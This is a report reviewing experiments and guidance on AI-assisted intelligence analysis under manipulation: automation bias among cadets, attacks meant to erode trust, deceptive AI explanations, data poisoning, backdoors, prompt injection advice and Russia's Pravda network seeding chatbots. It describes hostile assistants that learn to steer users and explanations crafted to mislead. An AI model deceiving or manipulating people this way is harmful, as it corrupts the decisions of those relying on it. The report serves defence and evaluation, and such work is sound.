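Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, counted good and bad changes separately. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all 25 or younger, who had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the suggestion, the AI misled cadets in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

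Even these higher figures probably understate the problem. Judging by the number of trials, Kahn and colleagues also seem to have counted people whose first answer was wrong and matched the AI's, so they had no right answer to give up. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the comparison group 52%, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice made cadets abandon about 11% of their right answers and the comparison group about 35%.

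Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later, all attended one American institution, and were better at the task. AI background did not predict errors in the adjusted analysis, which counts against an explanation based on AI education. Still, the result weakens the first experiment's assumption that members of the public would behave like the military personnel who do this work.

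Both experiments could measure only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. They could not measure the kind of error the navy wants in the port case, an error of omission, in which an AI raises no alarm and nobody looks further.

### When a person and a model work together

Having people check AI output can worsen results even when nobody attacks the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. Combinations did better than either partner alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse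 than the AI alone where it outperformed people.

This average does not show that human checking is useless against manipulation, because an attack can make the usually better partner the worse one. Suppose an analyst answers a yes-or-no question before seeing the AI's answer. The analyst is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$. After wrong advice, the analyst gives up a right answer with probability $w$, and after right advice corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$. If their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

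$$h-h(1-a)w+(1-h)ac$$

A hypothetical analyst is right 80% of the time, gives up 20% of right answers when the AI disagrees, and corrects half of the wrong ones when the AI is right. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the pair is right 89% of the time, which is worse than the tool alone. On attacked items, where the tool is always wrong, the pair is still right 64% of the time. If an opponent attacks one item in 1,000, checking every item is worthwhile only if missing an attack does about 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That may well be true of a naval deployment but not of a routine translation.

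The benefit depends on the analyst forming an answer that the attack has not influenced. An analyst who reads only the AI's summary of the ten documents cannot do that.

### Making people distrust a good tool

An opponent can also gain by making analysts ignore a tool that works. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a real attack on a model and 225 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants chose which of nine kinds of bird a picture showed, saw the model's answer and then made a final choice. The model was normally 96% accurate. The researchers altered the pixels of five of the first 16 pictures so that the model mislabelled them. For some participants they chose the five at random, and for others they chose pictures that people found easy. Ten unaltered pictures followed,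 all of which the model labelled correctly.

People who had seen the model fail on easy pictures later agreed with it less often, though the choice of pictures explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement. The effect on stated trust was smaller and fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. There was no significant effect on how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing. The choice of wrong label did not seem to matter, even when it was the bird that the model rated least similar. Every group saw five attacks, so the experiment cannot show how much the attacks reduced trust compared with no attack.

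Fan and colleagues call performance the primary anchor of trust, and their model of reliance uses the AI's recent performance. The bird experiment suggests that people's ability to recognise an error also matters. In the port case, the navy could make the detector label an obvious fishing boat as a warship several times, and analysts might then discount a correct detection of a real warship. This would be particularly harmful if the detector were better than the analysts at finding small ships.

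Lu and colleagues suggest making the model more robust on cases that people find easy, and using those cases as decoys to detect attackers. Either defence could help against an opponent who wants to damage trust, but an opponent who wants an error to go unnoticed would choose cases that people find hard.

The same team wrote software that decides when to attack. It estimates a person's trust from whether they accepted earlier advice, then compares the expected loss of trust with the penalty for another attack. At moderate penalties, it did better than attacking always, never, at random or only on easy cases. But the researchers tested it on simulated users, whose behaviour they had partly modelled on that of the real participants.

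*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an adaptive attacker on teams of three people, who answered trivia questions with an AI assistant they didn't know was hostile. The assistant learned how the players' trust changed and used this to steer the group towards worse decisions. This worked with both models of trust the researchers tried, one inspired by earlier research and the other learned from data. However, this attacker controlled the whole assistant and could observe the players, while a navy that can only publish documents has much less control and usually gets no immediate response.

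### Explanations written to mislead

A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more believable. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,192 people in the United States. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each one and could then revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately false. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

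False verdicts given without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason raised the first by a further 0.32 points and lowered the second by another 0.72. The stronger effect on true headlines is worrying for the port case, because the navy would gain if an analyst merely doubted the genuine reports of loading.

Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison. The difference may partly reflect what people already believed, because an honest explanation often confirms a correct first impression and gives people little reason to change their rating.

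Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, compared people's trust in right and wrong AI answers that came with similar explanations. They showed 205 people, recruited from a US university and Mechanical Turk, 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and its reasons. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on. They cited the explanation in about 65% of cases, where average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

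These two averages overstate how gullible people were. They leave out cases where people said they relied on their own knowledge, as someone who recognised a wrong answer probably would have. In those cases, people rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 and in right ones at 5.76. The explanations therefore did not usefully warn people who could not judge the answer for themselves. The study recorded only stated trust, so it does not show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer.

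Explanations with citations or statistics and a neutral tone were among the most persuasive, while flattery and emotional language usually did worse. This is a problem for intelligence agencies, because their reports are supposed to be neutral and well sourced. A report that a language model writes in this style will sound just as credible when a planted document has made it wrong.

Feeling well informed about a subject is different from knowing the answer, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether knowledge protects people. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a false explanation. In *When AI Persuades*, people who relied on their knowledge distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better. An agency that wants to know which analysts can check a tool should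 test them instead of asking how confident they are.

An attacker can also tailor explanations to the way people use them. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes models trained to predict how people combine an AI's recommendations and explanations into a decision. The researchers used these models to alter explanations so that they pushed decisions in a chosen direction. In one case, the altered explanations made people's decisions less fair to a protected group, and participants generally noticed nothing odd. When the researchers used the same method to improve decisions, it worked in most tasks.

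### Explanations, reliability labels and practice

Danry and colleagues cite earlier research that found honest explanations can help people rely on AI less when it is wrong. But they also cite evidence that people often do not engage with an explanation's content unless something forces them to. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

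Checking the logic of an AI's explanation may help people who check its output. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not support the verdict. An example of such an explanation would be "no ships are loading because the port has a new harbourmaster". They recommend teaching people to spot such gaps, but did not test training. A careful opponent would use a valid argument with a false premise, such as a fabricated statement that the quay is closed for repairs, and checking the logic alone would not expose the false premise. In an earlier experiment, Danry and colleagues found that people judged arguments more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it told them the reason.

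Telling users how reliable a tool is can also backfire. In the aircraft experiments, participants were sometimes told that their adviser had been tested extensively and sometimes that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the testing had been extensive, while the comparison group changed theirs almost equally often under both descriptions. The description had nothing to do with whether a suggestion was right, so the cadets were responding to an empty assurance, although Kahn and colleagues treat their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Even an accurate test record is weak evidence of how a model will perform under attack.

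The same problem affects detectors' confidence scores. An attacked model produces its score and the wrong label in the same computation, so an attack that changes the label can also produce a high score. Before relying on such scores, an agency would need to test whether displaying them helps analysts when the model is under attack.

Having analysts judge an item before they see the AI's answer is promising, because it gives them an independent view to defend. Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing", design features that make people think before they accept an answer, can reduce overreliance. The aircraft, bird and headline experiments all asked for the participant's own answer first. None had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they cannot show how much this step helped. Even with this step, wrong advice changed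 some right answers. An agency also cannot have analysts do this for millions of items that a sorting model discards.

Planting known errors in routine work could give analysts regular practice at catching them. The experiments with practice rounds did not test this, because every participant got the same practice. Analysts who saw too many planted errors might also start to reject correct output. In *When AI Persuades*, trust fell gradually as participants repeatedly detected wrong answers, although it recovered after runs of right ones. An agency could check for this by measuring how often analysts accept correct answers as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

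An agency could also plant errors to find out what its analysts miss. If it hid 50 manipulated summaries among ordinary work over a year and analysts caught 30, the catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The result would apply only to manipulations similar to the planted ones. It would be most useful if the planted summaries had already passed the agency's automatic filter, because analysts may miss the same manipulations that the filter misses.

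### Structured techniques tested on intelligence analysts

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on working analysts. The analyst makes a table with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Official American and British handbooks for analysts include it.

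Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not in a hypothesis-testing task. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reached a similarly discouraging result when they compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort, one that had recently trained in ACH and used it, and one that was untrained. The ACH group was marginally less accurate in assigning probabilities, and its probabilities were less coherent. For example, an analyst who puts the chance of a deployment at 70% and of no deployment at 50% is incoherent, because the two must add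 up to 100%. In another experiment, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

Mandel and colleagues also examined statistical corrections, which change the analysts' numbers after they have finished. The simplest correction in the example takes ten points off each estimate, giving 60% and 40%. Earlier research had found that such corrections could improve accuracy, as could averages that give some people's judgements more weight than others'. These methods would do little against a successful deception, because an analyst convinced by planted reports can still give perfectly coherent probabilities.

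ACH is also particularly vulnerable to source flooding. Analysts assess each item separately, which discourages them from considering how items depend on each other. If an analyst enters six planted documents and four genuine ones as separate rows, ACH favours the navy's story, just as a simple vote would. Combining documents by the same author into a single row would help only if the analyst recognised that they shared an author.

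None of these tests involved an AI tool or a deliberately planted document, so they do not show how ACH performs against manipulation. They do make it hard to justify relying on ACH as the main human defence. Critics also warn that structured techniques can overcorrect, for example by replacing overconfidence with underconfidence. An analyst who has overcorrected may give too little weight to a genuine report of loading.

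### What carries over to intelligence work

None of the experiments described here tested professional analysts against an attacker who adapted to them. The table shows how close each came.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the errors | Attacker adapted to participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | Random errors | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Random errors | No |
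| Lu and colleagues | 225 online workers | Attacked image model | Only with simulated users |
| Danry and colleagues | 1,192 online participants | Deliberately false verdicts | No |
| *When AI Persuades* | 205 people from a university and online | Deliberately wrong answers | No |
| Musaffar and colleagues | Teams of three trivia players | Hostile assistant | Yes |
| Dhami and colleagues | 50 intelligence analysts | No AI | No |

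Expertise probably helps when analysts can check an answer against something they know. The cadets were much better than the comparison group at identifying aircraft, and were also harder to mislead. An experienced imagery analyst would probably also reject a detector's labelling of a familiar warship as a ferry. That advantage may disappear when the answer is based on documents in a language the analyst cannot read, because the tool supplies both the translation and the conclusion.

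Higher stakes could make analysts more careful than the participants in these experiments. Lu and colleagues paid participants a base rate of $1.20, and the cadets received a tiny amount of course credit. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. That caution would help against a manipulated answer, but it could also make analysts reject a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

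Time pressure varies too much within an agency for one experiment to represent it. An analyst with two days to write a paper on the port has far more time to check a source than someone with ten seconds to identify an aircraft, but a colleague who reviews hundreds of detections per shift may have little more than ten seconds for each. The aircraft results are more relevant to the colleague's work, and the studies of explanations are more relevant to the analyst's.

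Manipulation is also much rarer at work than in a laboratory. Half of the suggestions in the aircraft experiments were wrong, the bird researchers attacked five of their first 16 pictures, and three quarters of the answers in *When AI Persuades* were wrong. If an analyst checks 20 answers a day and an opponent has manipulated one in 10,000, the analyst will see a manipulated answer about once every two working years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore overestimate how alert analysts would be during a real attack.

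## What analysts report and what agencies require

Few of the experiments on AI advice involved working analysts, but researchers have interviewed analysts about their tools, and agencies have written rules for using them. The interviews and rules show what analysts need and what agencies expect, but not whether meeting those needs and expectations protects an agency, because nobody in these studies faced an opponent who was manipulating the AI.

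### What analysts need from an explanation

The most detailed recent study is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), commissioned by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, some of them in focus groups, and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. They explicitly left adversarial attacks for others to study.

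Analysts mainly need a way to check an answer. With a language model, this means accurate citations that lead to the original material. With other models, Hughes and colleagues say analysts should expect to see error rates and information about where the model and its training data came from. The error rates should include precision (the share of flagged objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the model flags). If a detector flags 120 ships as warships, 90 of them correctly, and misses 10 other warships, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%.

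In the port example, citations would lead the analyst to the planted shipping notice, and the origin of the training data might raise doubts about a supplier. The error rates would help less, since they come from images the navy had not tampered with.

Analysts also need enough knowledge to use this information. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) reviews 131 texts and draws its themes from 87 of them. Most of the texts concern American agencies. Because so few deal directly with intelligence analysis, the review also draws on research on predictive policing. It describes interviews with analysts about AI, conducted by Vogel and colleagues (2021). Analysts often cannot see a model's blind spots, though programmers may be able to. Vogel and colleagues therefore want analysts to be able to use a model's assessments productively, recognise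 the limits of its data and methods, and find other sources to fill the gaps.

The last of these skills is the most useful against manipulation. An analyst who knows that a ship detector works poorly on partly covered vessels can ask for a radar image without proving that anyone has attacked the detector.

Besides accuracy, the analysts worried that sharing material through an AI platform could expose a source or lose the background knowledge that colleagues usually pass on in conversation. That knowledge can matter when someone is trying to deceive them. For example, a colleague might mention that a local newspaper changed owners last month, which no search tool would retrieve if nobody had written it down.

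Analysts may also ignore a tool that creates extra work. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a 2019 Deloitte report about a US federal agency that used AI to generate leads for its investigators. The investigators were already producing their own leads, had little time, and rarely followed up the ones from the AI. Analysts could likewise ignore a tool that warns of manipulated documents, even if it raises few false alarms, unless managers set aside time to investigate its warnings.

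A good explanation also depends on who receives it. Baber, McCormick and Apperley argue in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* that agreement on which features matter depends on the knowledge and experience of both sides, and that explaining is therefore largely a matter of bringing the two sides into agreement. For example, a heat map over a quay that is informative to an imagery analyst may mean nothing to the minister who reads the assessment.

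Concerns about AI in American intelligence were common before chatbots arrived. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in the Intelligence Community* (Wolfberg, 2022), published in the National Intelligence University's *Caracristi Monographs*, is a systematic review of the reasons for these concerns, the problems raised and the solutions offered. Such a review can show which concerns recur in the literature, but not which of the proposed solutions work.

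### What senior readers need

Senior officials have less time than analysts and usually take the confidence ratings in an assessment at face value. One participant in the British study thought a report had failed if it took any skill to interpret. In the exercise, the 16 officials had to respond to a fictional threat to an election, using assessments based on invented output from a machine-learning classifier.

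The analysts examined AI-based findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. A minority asked how the model had been trained and tested. All were uncomfortable relying on a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted other evidence to support its findings. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered its findings a good reason to investigate further, but not enough on their own for a high-stakes decision.

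That caution would help against a manipulated detector if the supporting evidence was independent, which ten documents from a flooded search would not be. The officials also knew that researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful. The exercise gave them something suspicious to examine, whereas the navy in the port example wants an assessment that gives no cause for concern.

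Technical detail also caused problems. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One official said they knew too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a plain main text with technical details available on request, and short, optional expert briefings before important decisions.

Analysts need an explanation detailed enough for them to find errors, while senior readers need to know how far they can rely on the conclusion and who has checked it. Most participants thought that a final report usually needed to say only that AI had been used, because the analyst remained responsible for weighing its limitations. Some uses, such as checking one source against another, might not need a mention.

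Hughes and colleagues propose connecting the two in stages. Analysts would first summarise the technical measures as the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combine these into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help them choose the standard British terms for probability and confidence in the final assessment.

This is convenient for the reader, but it could hide an attack, because a ship detector with a good record would keep its high rating even while the navy covers its decks with patterned sheets. Analysts could state separately in the assessment that the navy knew when the satellite would pass and had reason to hide its ships.

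### Human-centred measures from Dstl

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), draws on reading, conversations with people at all levels, and observation of experts using old systems and new AI tools. It does not say how many people took part. Some analysts said working with AI felt like babysitting a narrow-minded genius.

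Dstl proposes eight principles. To prepare, agencies should help analysts to help themselves, map how old and new systems connect, work out the steps in each task, and settle research ethics early. For evaluation, they should use a NASA questionnaire on workload and run trials with real users and real problems. They should also make systems transparent enough for analysts to trust, and work out from the start how to tell whether a conclusion is right.

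That last principle is the most relevant to manipulation. It prompts questions such as where a dataset came from, why somebody produced it, who gains from it, and whether it is what it is said to be. Dstl gives the example of crime figures, which depend partly on whether an officer records an offence or gives a verbal warning. The same questions apply to a planted shipping notice. An analyst who asks why a ministry published a notice about an ordinary week at a quiet port may begin to suspect it.

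The questions can also expose tools that are unsuitable even when nobody has attacked them. Blanchard and Taddeo describe EMBERS, an IARPA-funded system that forecast civil unrest in Latin America. It judged the emotional tone of text with a word list that researchers had built from the reactions of American college students, who gave some of the highest scores to words such as "graduate" and "diploma". Nobody had sabotaged the list, but its history showed that it did not suit the task.

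Dstl is more sceptical of controlled experiments than most AI researchers. It argues that in military intelligence there are often too few people to test, and nobody knows what would have happened if commanders had chosen differently. So it also values users' own accounts of how well a system works, even when users misjudge their performance. These accounts are a reasonable way to find out whether a tool is frustrating or slow, but a poor way to find out whether it resists manipulation, because a successful attack leaves the user satisfied.

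The guidance also defends expert intuition. Firefighters and surgeons often decide by recognising a situation like one they have met before, without weighing options one by one, and Dstl wants AI to support analysts who think this way. An experienced analyst may well sense that a port looks wrong before being able to say why. But an opponent who knows what a normal week at the port looks like can stage one, and the analyst's intuition would then help the opponent.

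### What Directive 203 asks of an AI-assisted product

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for finished analysis by American intelligence agencies. It grew out of the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress required the agencies to make someone responsible for analytic quality. The directive dates from 2007 and was last amended in 2022. It requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating information from judgement, and considering alternatives.

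In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) asked what a generative AI tool would have to do for an analyst to meet two of these nine standards. McMahon, a senior US government analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. He derived his conditions from the directive's wording and reported no test results. He excluded poisoning and prompt injection to focus on how analysts use a tool's output.

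The first of the two standards requires analysts to separate underlying information from assumptions and judgements. Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that reports only that the suspect "drove evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. McMahon wants the tool to quote the facts, cite the report, and identify the source for the inference that such driving may indicate an attempt to shake off followers. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

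A language model can produce text in this form, and an analyst can check much of it against the cited report. But a product based on a planted document can pass that check and meet the standard even though its judgement is wrong. The model could quote the false shipping notice exactly, cite it, label "the quay is closed for repairs" as information and "no deployment is likely" as a judgement, and give a sensible argument linking the two.

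The second standard requires an analysis of alternatives. According to McMahon, the tool's output would have to include plausible explanations other than the main one, their assumptions, and the reasons each is weaker. Language models can list alternatives quickly, which could help an analyst who has settled on one answer too early. However, a model given ten documents about routine traffic will probably suggest variations on routine traffic. For every question that interests an opponent, an agency could require analysts to consider the possibility that somebody planted or staged part of the evidence. The analyst would then have to describe what the evidence would look like if that were true.

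McMahon did not examine the standard on uncertainty in the same way. AI makes this standard harder to meet because analysts must explain why they are uncertain, and a model's confidence score does not show the reasons, even when no attack has distorted it. An analyst can still meet the standard by describing the uncertainty in the evidence, but copying the model's score into the report would not be enough.

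The standard on sources covers the quality and credibility of "underlying sources, data, and methodologies". McMahon thinks "methodologies" is broad enough to include a note on how AI contributed, but he adds that in practice analysts may not know when software sorted, translated or summarised material before it reached them. If a manipulated sorting model has discarded the two local reports of loading, an analyst cannot describe their quality or even know that they are missing, so the requirement to use all available sources goes unmet even though no one has broken a rule.

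To make responsibility clear, McMahon proposes adding a paragraph to the directive that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately limits the requirement to judgements, excluding the large volumes of data that AI may have processed earlier. The amendment would discourage analysts from signing off a draft they could not defend, but it would not protect them from a sorting model that hides evidence.

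Holding analysts responsible can also be unfair if they cannot check the tool. Blanchard and Taddeo report that Vogel and colleagues recommend giving analysts a way to challenge an algorithm's output and to seek redress when managers wrongly blame them for its bias. The same protection would make sense for an analyst who followed the rules and was deceived.

Checking takes time, but the standards also require timely analysis. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that Directive 203 should put more emphasis on usefulness to decision-makers, and accepts that speed will conflict with rigour and completeness. British standards require analysis to be comprehensive, and Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use a helpful AI tool could breach that requirement. But they also warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the tool saved.

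In October 2024, the White House issued a framework for AI in national security that barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without adequately warning the reader. Such a warning would be relevant to a report like the one the CIA generated with AI. It would prompt readers to be careful, but would not let them distinguish a sound report from a manipulated one.

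### Official security guidance

Security agencies give more specific advice about attacks. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It covers the data used to build and run AI systems, and the risks from suppliers, deliberate poisoning and gradual changes in the data. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, using hashes to detect changes, signing approved revisions and restricting access.

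If a training dataset's publisher had recorded a hash of each original file, the hashes would reveal when someone had taken over a lapsed web address in the dataset and replaced the file there. Neither hashes nor signatures show whether the original was true, so they protect an agency's own image archive better than a collection of pages from the open web.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a remedy as complete as the one for SQL injection. It advised developers to limit the damage with ordinary software rules. For example, a model that has just read an outsider's email should have no more power than the outsider.

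The NSA's advice would make it harder to tamper with the agency's data, and the NCSC's would restrict what a deceived model can do. Neither would stop a model from writing a slanted summary of a document it had permission to read. But the NCSC does warn buyers not to expect a filter to solve the problem, which is consistent with the results of adaptive attacks on published defences.

People can also look for hidden instructions themselves. In August 2026, Nico Dekens, who trains open-source investigators, published an exercise in which investigators inspect files that contain such instructions. Such practice could help someone who receives a single suspicious document, though not if the document is simply false. An agency could test whether the habit lasts by including similar files among the errors it plants in ordinary work.

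### Planning for some poisoning to succeed

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur despite efforts to prevent it, and to prepare procedures for working when they are unsure what to trust. It bases this on a review of attacks and defences, which found that poisoned examples that look valid are hard to screen out, that auditing models is expensive, and that methods for repairing poisoned models are immature.

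The advice is sensible even though evidence of real attacks is limited. Of the primer's four main cases, two were research demonstrations, one on web-scale datasets and one on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. These demonstrations show that poisoning is possible, but not how often opponents try it. An agency can justify a precaution that takes little effort, such as recording which assessments relied on which documents, without knowing how often attacks occur, but it would need a better estimate before retraining every model or cutting off a valuable source.

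Hershkovitz also points out that people and AI systems increasingly learn from the same sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets. If an opponent alters one of these sources, an analyst who looks up a model's claim may find the same false statement there and take it as confirmation. The port analyst would do better to check the claim against something the navy could not easily have edited, such as radar imagery or a copy of a page archived before the crisis.

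Poisoning may also be hard to recognise when it takes effect. The primer warns that a backdoor can stay inactive until a crisis and then look like ordinary decline in performance. Such decline is common; Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models deteriorated over time in 91% of cases. Investigating every drop as sabotage would waste most of an agency's effort, but retraining automatically might erase the evidence of an attack. An agency that kept a copy of the old model and its recent inputs could make a quick repair and still investigate later.

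In the port example, a prepared agency would already have decided who could suspend the ship detector, which analysts would count ships by eye in the meantime, how to trace and correct earlier reports, and how to tell senior readers. Hershkovitz warns that doubt about AI output can itself slow decisions and hand the initiative to the opponent. A navy might therefore gain from letting an agency discover one poisoned document, if the agency then stopped trusting the other nine.

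### Which recommendations have been tested

Published tests or mathematics support some of this advice, but much of it rests on professional judgement. The table lists the main recommendations and the evidence that each one helps against manipulation.

| Recommendation | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what a model can do after reading outside text | NCSC | Design guarantees and tests for actions, none for summaries |
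| Check hashes and signatures | NSA and partners | Cryptography detects later changes, not false originals |
| Train models on attacked examples | Hughes and colleagues | Tests show gains against similar attacks |
| Use LIME or SHAP to explain a model | Hughes and colleagues | Tests show that a dishonest supplier can fool both |
| Accredit AI systems before use | Hughes and colleagues | Judgement |
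| Teach analysts how AI works | Hughes and colleagues, McMahon | Judgement; experiments on AI background disagree |
| Make analysts rely on their own judgement | McMahon | Related experiments, but no direct test |
| Rehearse with unreliable AI | Hershkovitz | Judgement |

Untested advice may still be right. Accreditation, for example, would at least require someone to examine a model before analysts relied on it. Hughes and colleagues propose common minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, after which each organisation would test the model for its own task. But a certificate could create false confidence if the tests used only familiar attacks, and TrojAI's detectors often failed on models from outside their own round. Accreditation would therefore need to include new tests and expire after a set period.

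Blanchard and Taddeo recommend models that people can interpret directly, citing evidence that simple models often match complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. That could work for a table of port calls and cargo weights, where an analyst could read the model's rules and notice one that made no sense. The evidence does not extend to satellite images or free text, where agencies rely on large neural networks. Their other main proposal is regular ethical audits of the model and the organisation around it. These would make clear who was responsible for each step, but an auditor could complete the checklist without finding a backdoor.

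Training has broad support, and Ellison also argues for AI literacy in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*. What the training covers probably matters more than whether it is offered. A lesson on how neural networks work may raise an analyst's confidence without improving their ability to spot a planted document. The discouraging trials of analysis of competing hypotheses show that a plausible method can fail when analysts use it.

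Two of the proposals could produce the missing evidence. McMahon suggests that one committee write scenarios for using AI in a crisis and another work out how the tool might contribute to an intelligence failure. Hershkovitz wants war games in which AI output is plausible but unreliable. If organisers gave some teams a manipulated tool and others a clean one, without telling any team which it had, they could measure how often each group reached the right judgement. They could then repeat the game with teams that had taken a course or followed a new rule, to see whether the course or rule made any difference.

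## Manipulation observed outside the laboratory

Most public evidence of real attempts to manipulate AI comes from commercial chatbots, because anyone can question them and publish the answers. Outsiders cannot do this with an intelligence service's tools, and no public case appears to show an opponent changing a finished assessment by manipulating AI. The chatbot cases are still useful because many agency tools rely on similar models and search the same open web.

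### Portal Kombat and its routes into chatbots

Portal Kombat, also called the Pravda network, began publishing in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and says that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) examined the network's effect on chatbots in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to the report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in full, the network had 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. It wrote nothing original and copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

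The usual estimate of the Pravda network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is extrapolated from a sample in which the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, found an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours. The sample left out some of the most active sites. Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, arrived at a lower figure for 2024, about 6,000 articles a day or 2.2 million a year, but found up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. The German edition seems to have slowed. The broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 German articles in three years, an average of about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

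Few people read these sites. One English-language site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. Sadeghi and Blachez infer that the network's content is meant for machines. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, described that aim at a roundtable there in January 2025, saying that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The inference is plausible, but low readership could also mean that the network is bad at reaching people.

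Articles from the Pravda network can reach a chatbot through its training data or a web search, and Viginum found that the network uses search engine optimisation to rank higher in results. The articles can also reach a chatbot through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. If a Wikipedia page repeats a false claim from one of those links, a filter that blocks only the network's own sites will not block that page.

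### Why the audits disagree

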